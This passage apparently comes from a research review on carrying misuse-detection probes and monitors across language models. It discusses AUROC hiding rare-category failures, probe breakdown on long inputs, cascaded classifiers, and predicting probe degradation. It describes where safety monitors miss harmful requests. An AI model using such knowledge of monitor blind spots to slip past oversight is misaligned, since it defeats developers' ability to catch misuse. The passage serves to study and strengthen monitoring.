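When a test set contains several kinds of harmful request, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common it is. Suppose a transferred monitor has an AUROC of 0.97 on the kinds that make up 98% of the test set, and is at chance on a rare kind that makes up the other 2%. Its overall AUROC is 0.96. If the rare kind is assistance with a biological weapon, the monitor's most important failure is easy to miss because it lowers the overall AUROC by only 0.01.

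Maps fitted on ordinary text have the same weakness, since they can distort a direction that hardly varies in such text. The only reliable check is to test the rare cases on the new model, which takes more examples than teams often have. If a monitor catches all of 59 independently sampled cases, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such cases. To be equally confident that it catches at least 99%, the team would need 299 cases without a miss.

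Work on monitors for practical use suggests that new kinds of input can cause problems even when the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes for misuse in cyberattacks did not generalise well from short inputs to long ones. They designed new probes for long inputs, and their findings informed monitors that Google has deployed in Gemini. A probe therefore has to work across the lengths and formats of real conversations as well as across models.

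*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor with a fixed policy for one target model. The researchers tested transfer from simulated tools to environments where the tools really run, but they describe transfer to other deployed systems as an open question. Their labels came from a language model acting as judge, so a second team's monitor could agree with theirs just because both teams used the same judge.

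### When partial universality is enough

A transferred representation does not have to be perfect if a later step can correct its errors, and retraining is the clearest example. Chen and colleagues' feature probes needed new weights in the larger model, but the transferred features were still useful. A probe on 20 of them has 21 parameters to fit, compared with 769 for a probe on all of Pythia-160m's activations, so it should need fewer labelled examples. Chen and colleagues also used transferred sparse autoencoders as a starting point for training new ones, which cut the computation needed to reach a given quality by 30–50%. Further training could correct any features that had transferred badly.

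A monitor that only selects requests for closer inspection also requires less evidence. Kramár and colleagues paired probes, which need little compute, with language models prompted to act as classifiers, and the combination gave the best accuracy while still using little compute. If the probe passes suspicious requests to the second classifier, that classifier can correct false alarms but cannot catch requests the probe misses, so the probe's miss rate still needs testing on the new model. Running the second classifier on a random sample of unflagged requests would help to estimate that rate.

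Knowledge of how representations usually change can also guide testing. Duan trained a predictor on features available before an update, such as the layer, the kind of update and the quality of the original probe. When a team could recheck only 30% of its monitors, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simple lookup table or random choice. The predictor requires only a modest kind of universality, in which some patterns of failure recur. It did not clearly beat the lookup table on a model outside its training data, so this universality has so far held better across updates than across models.
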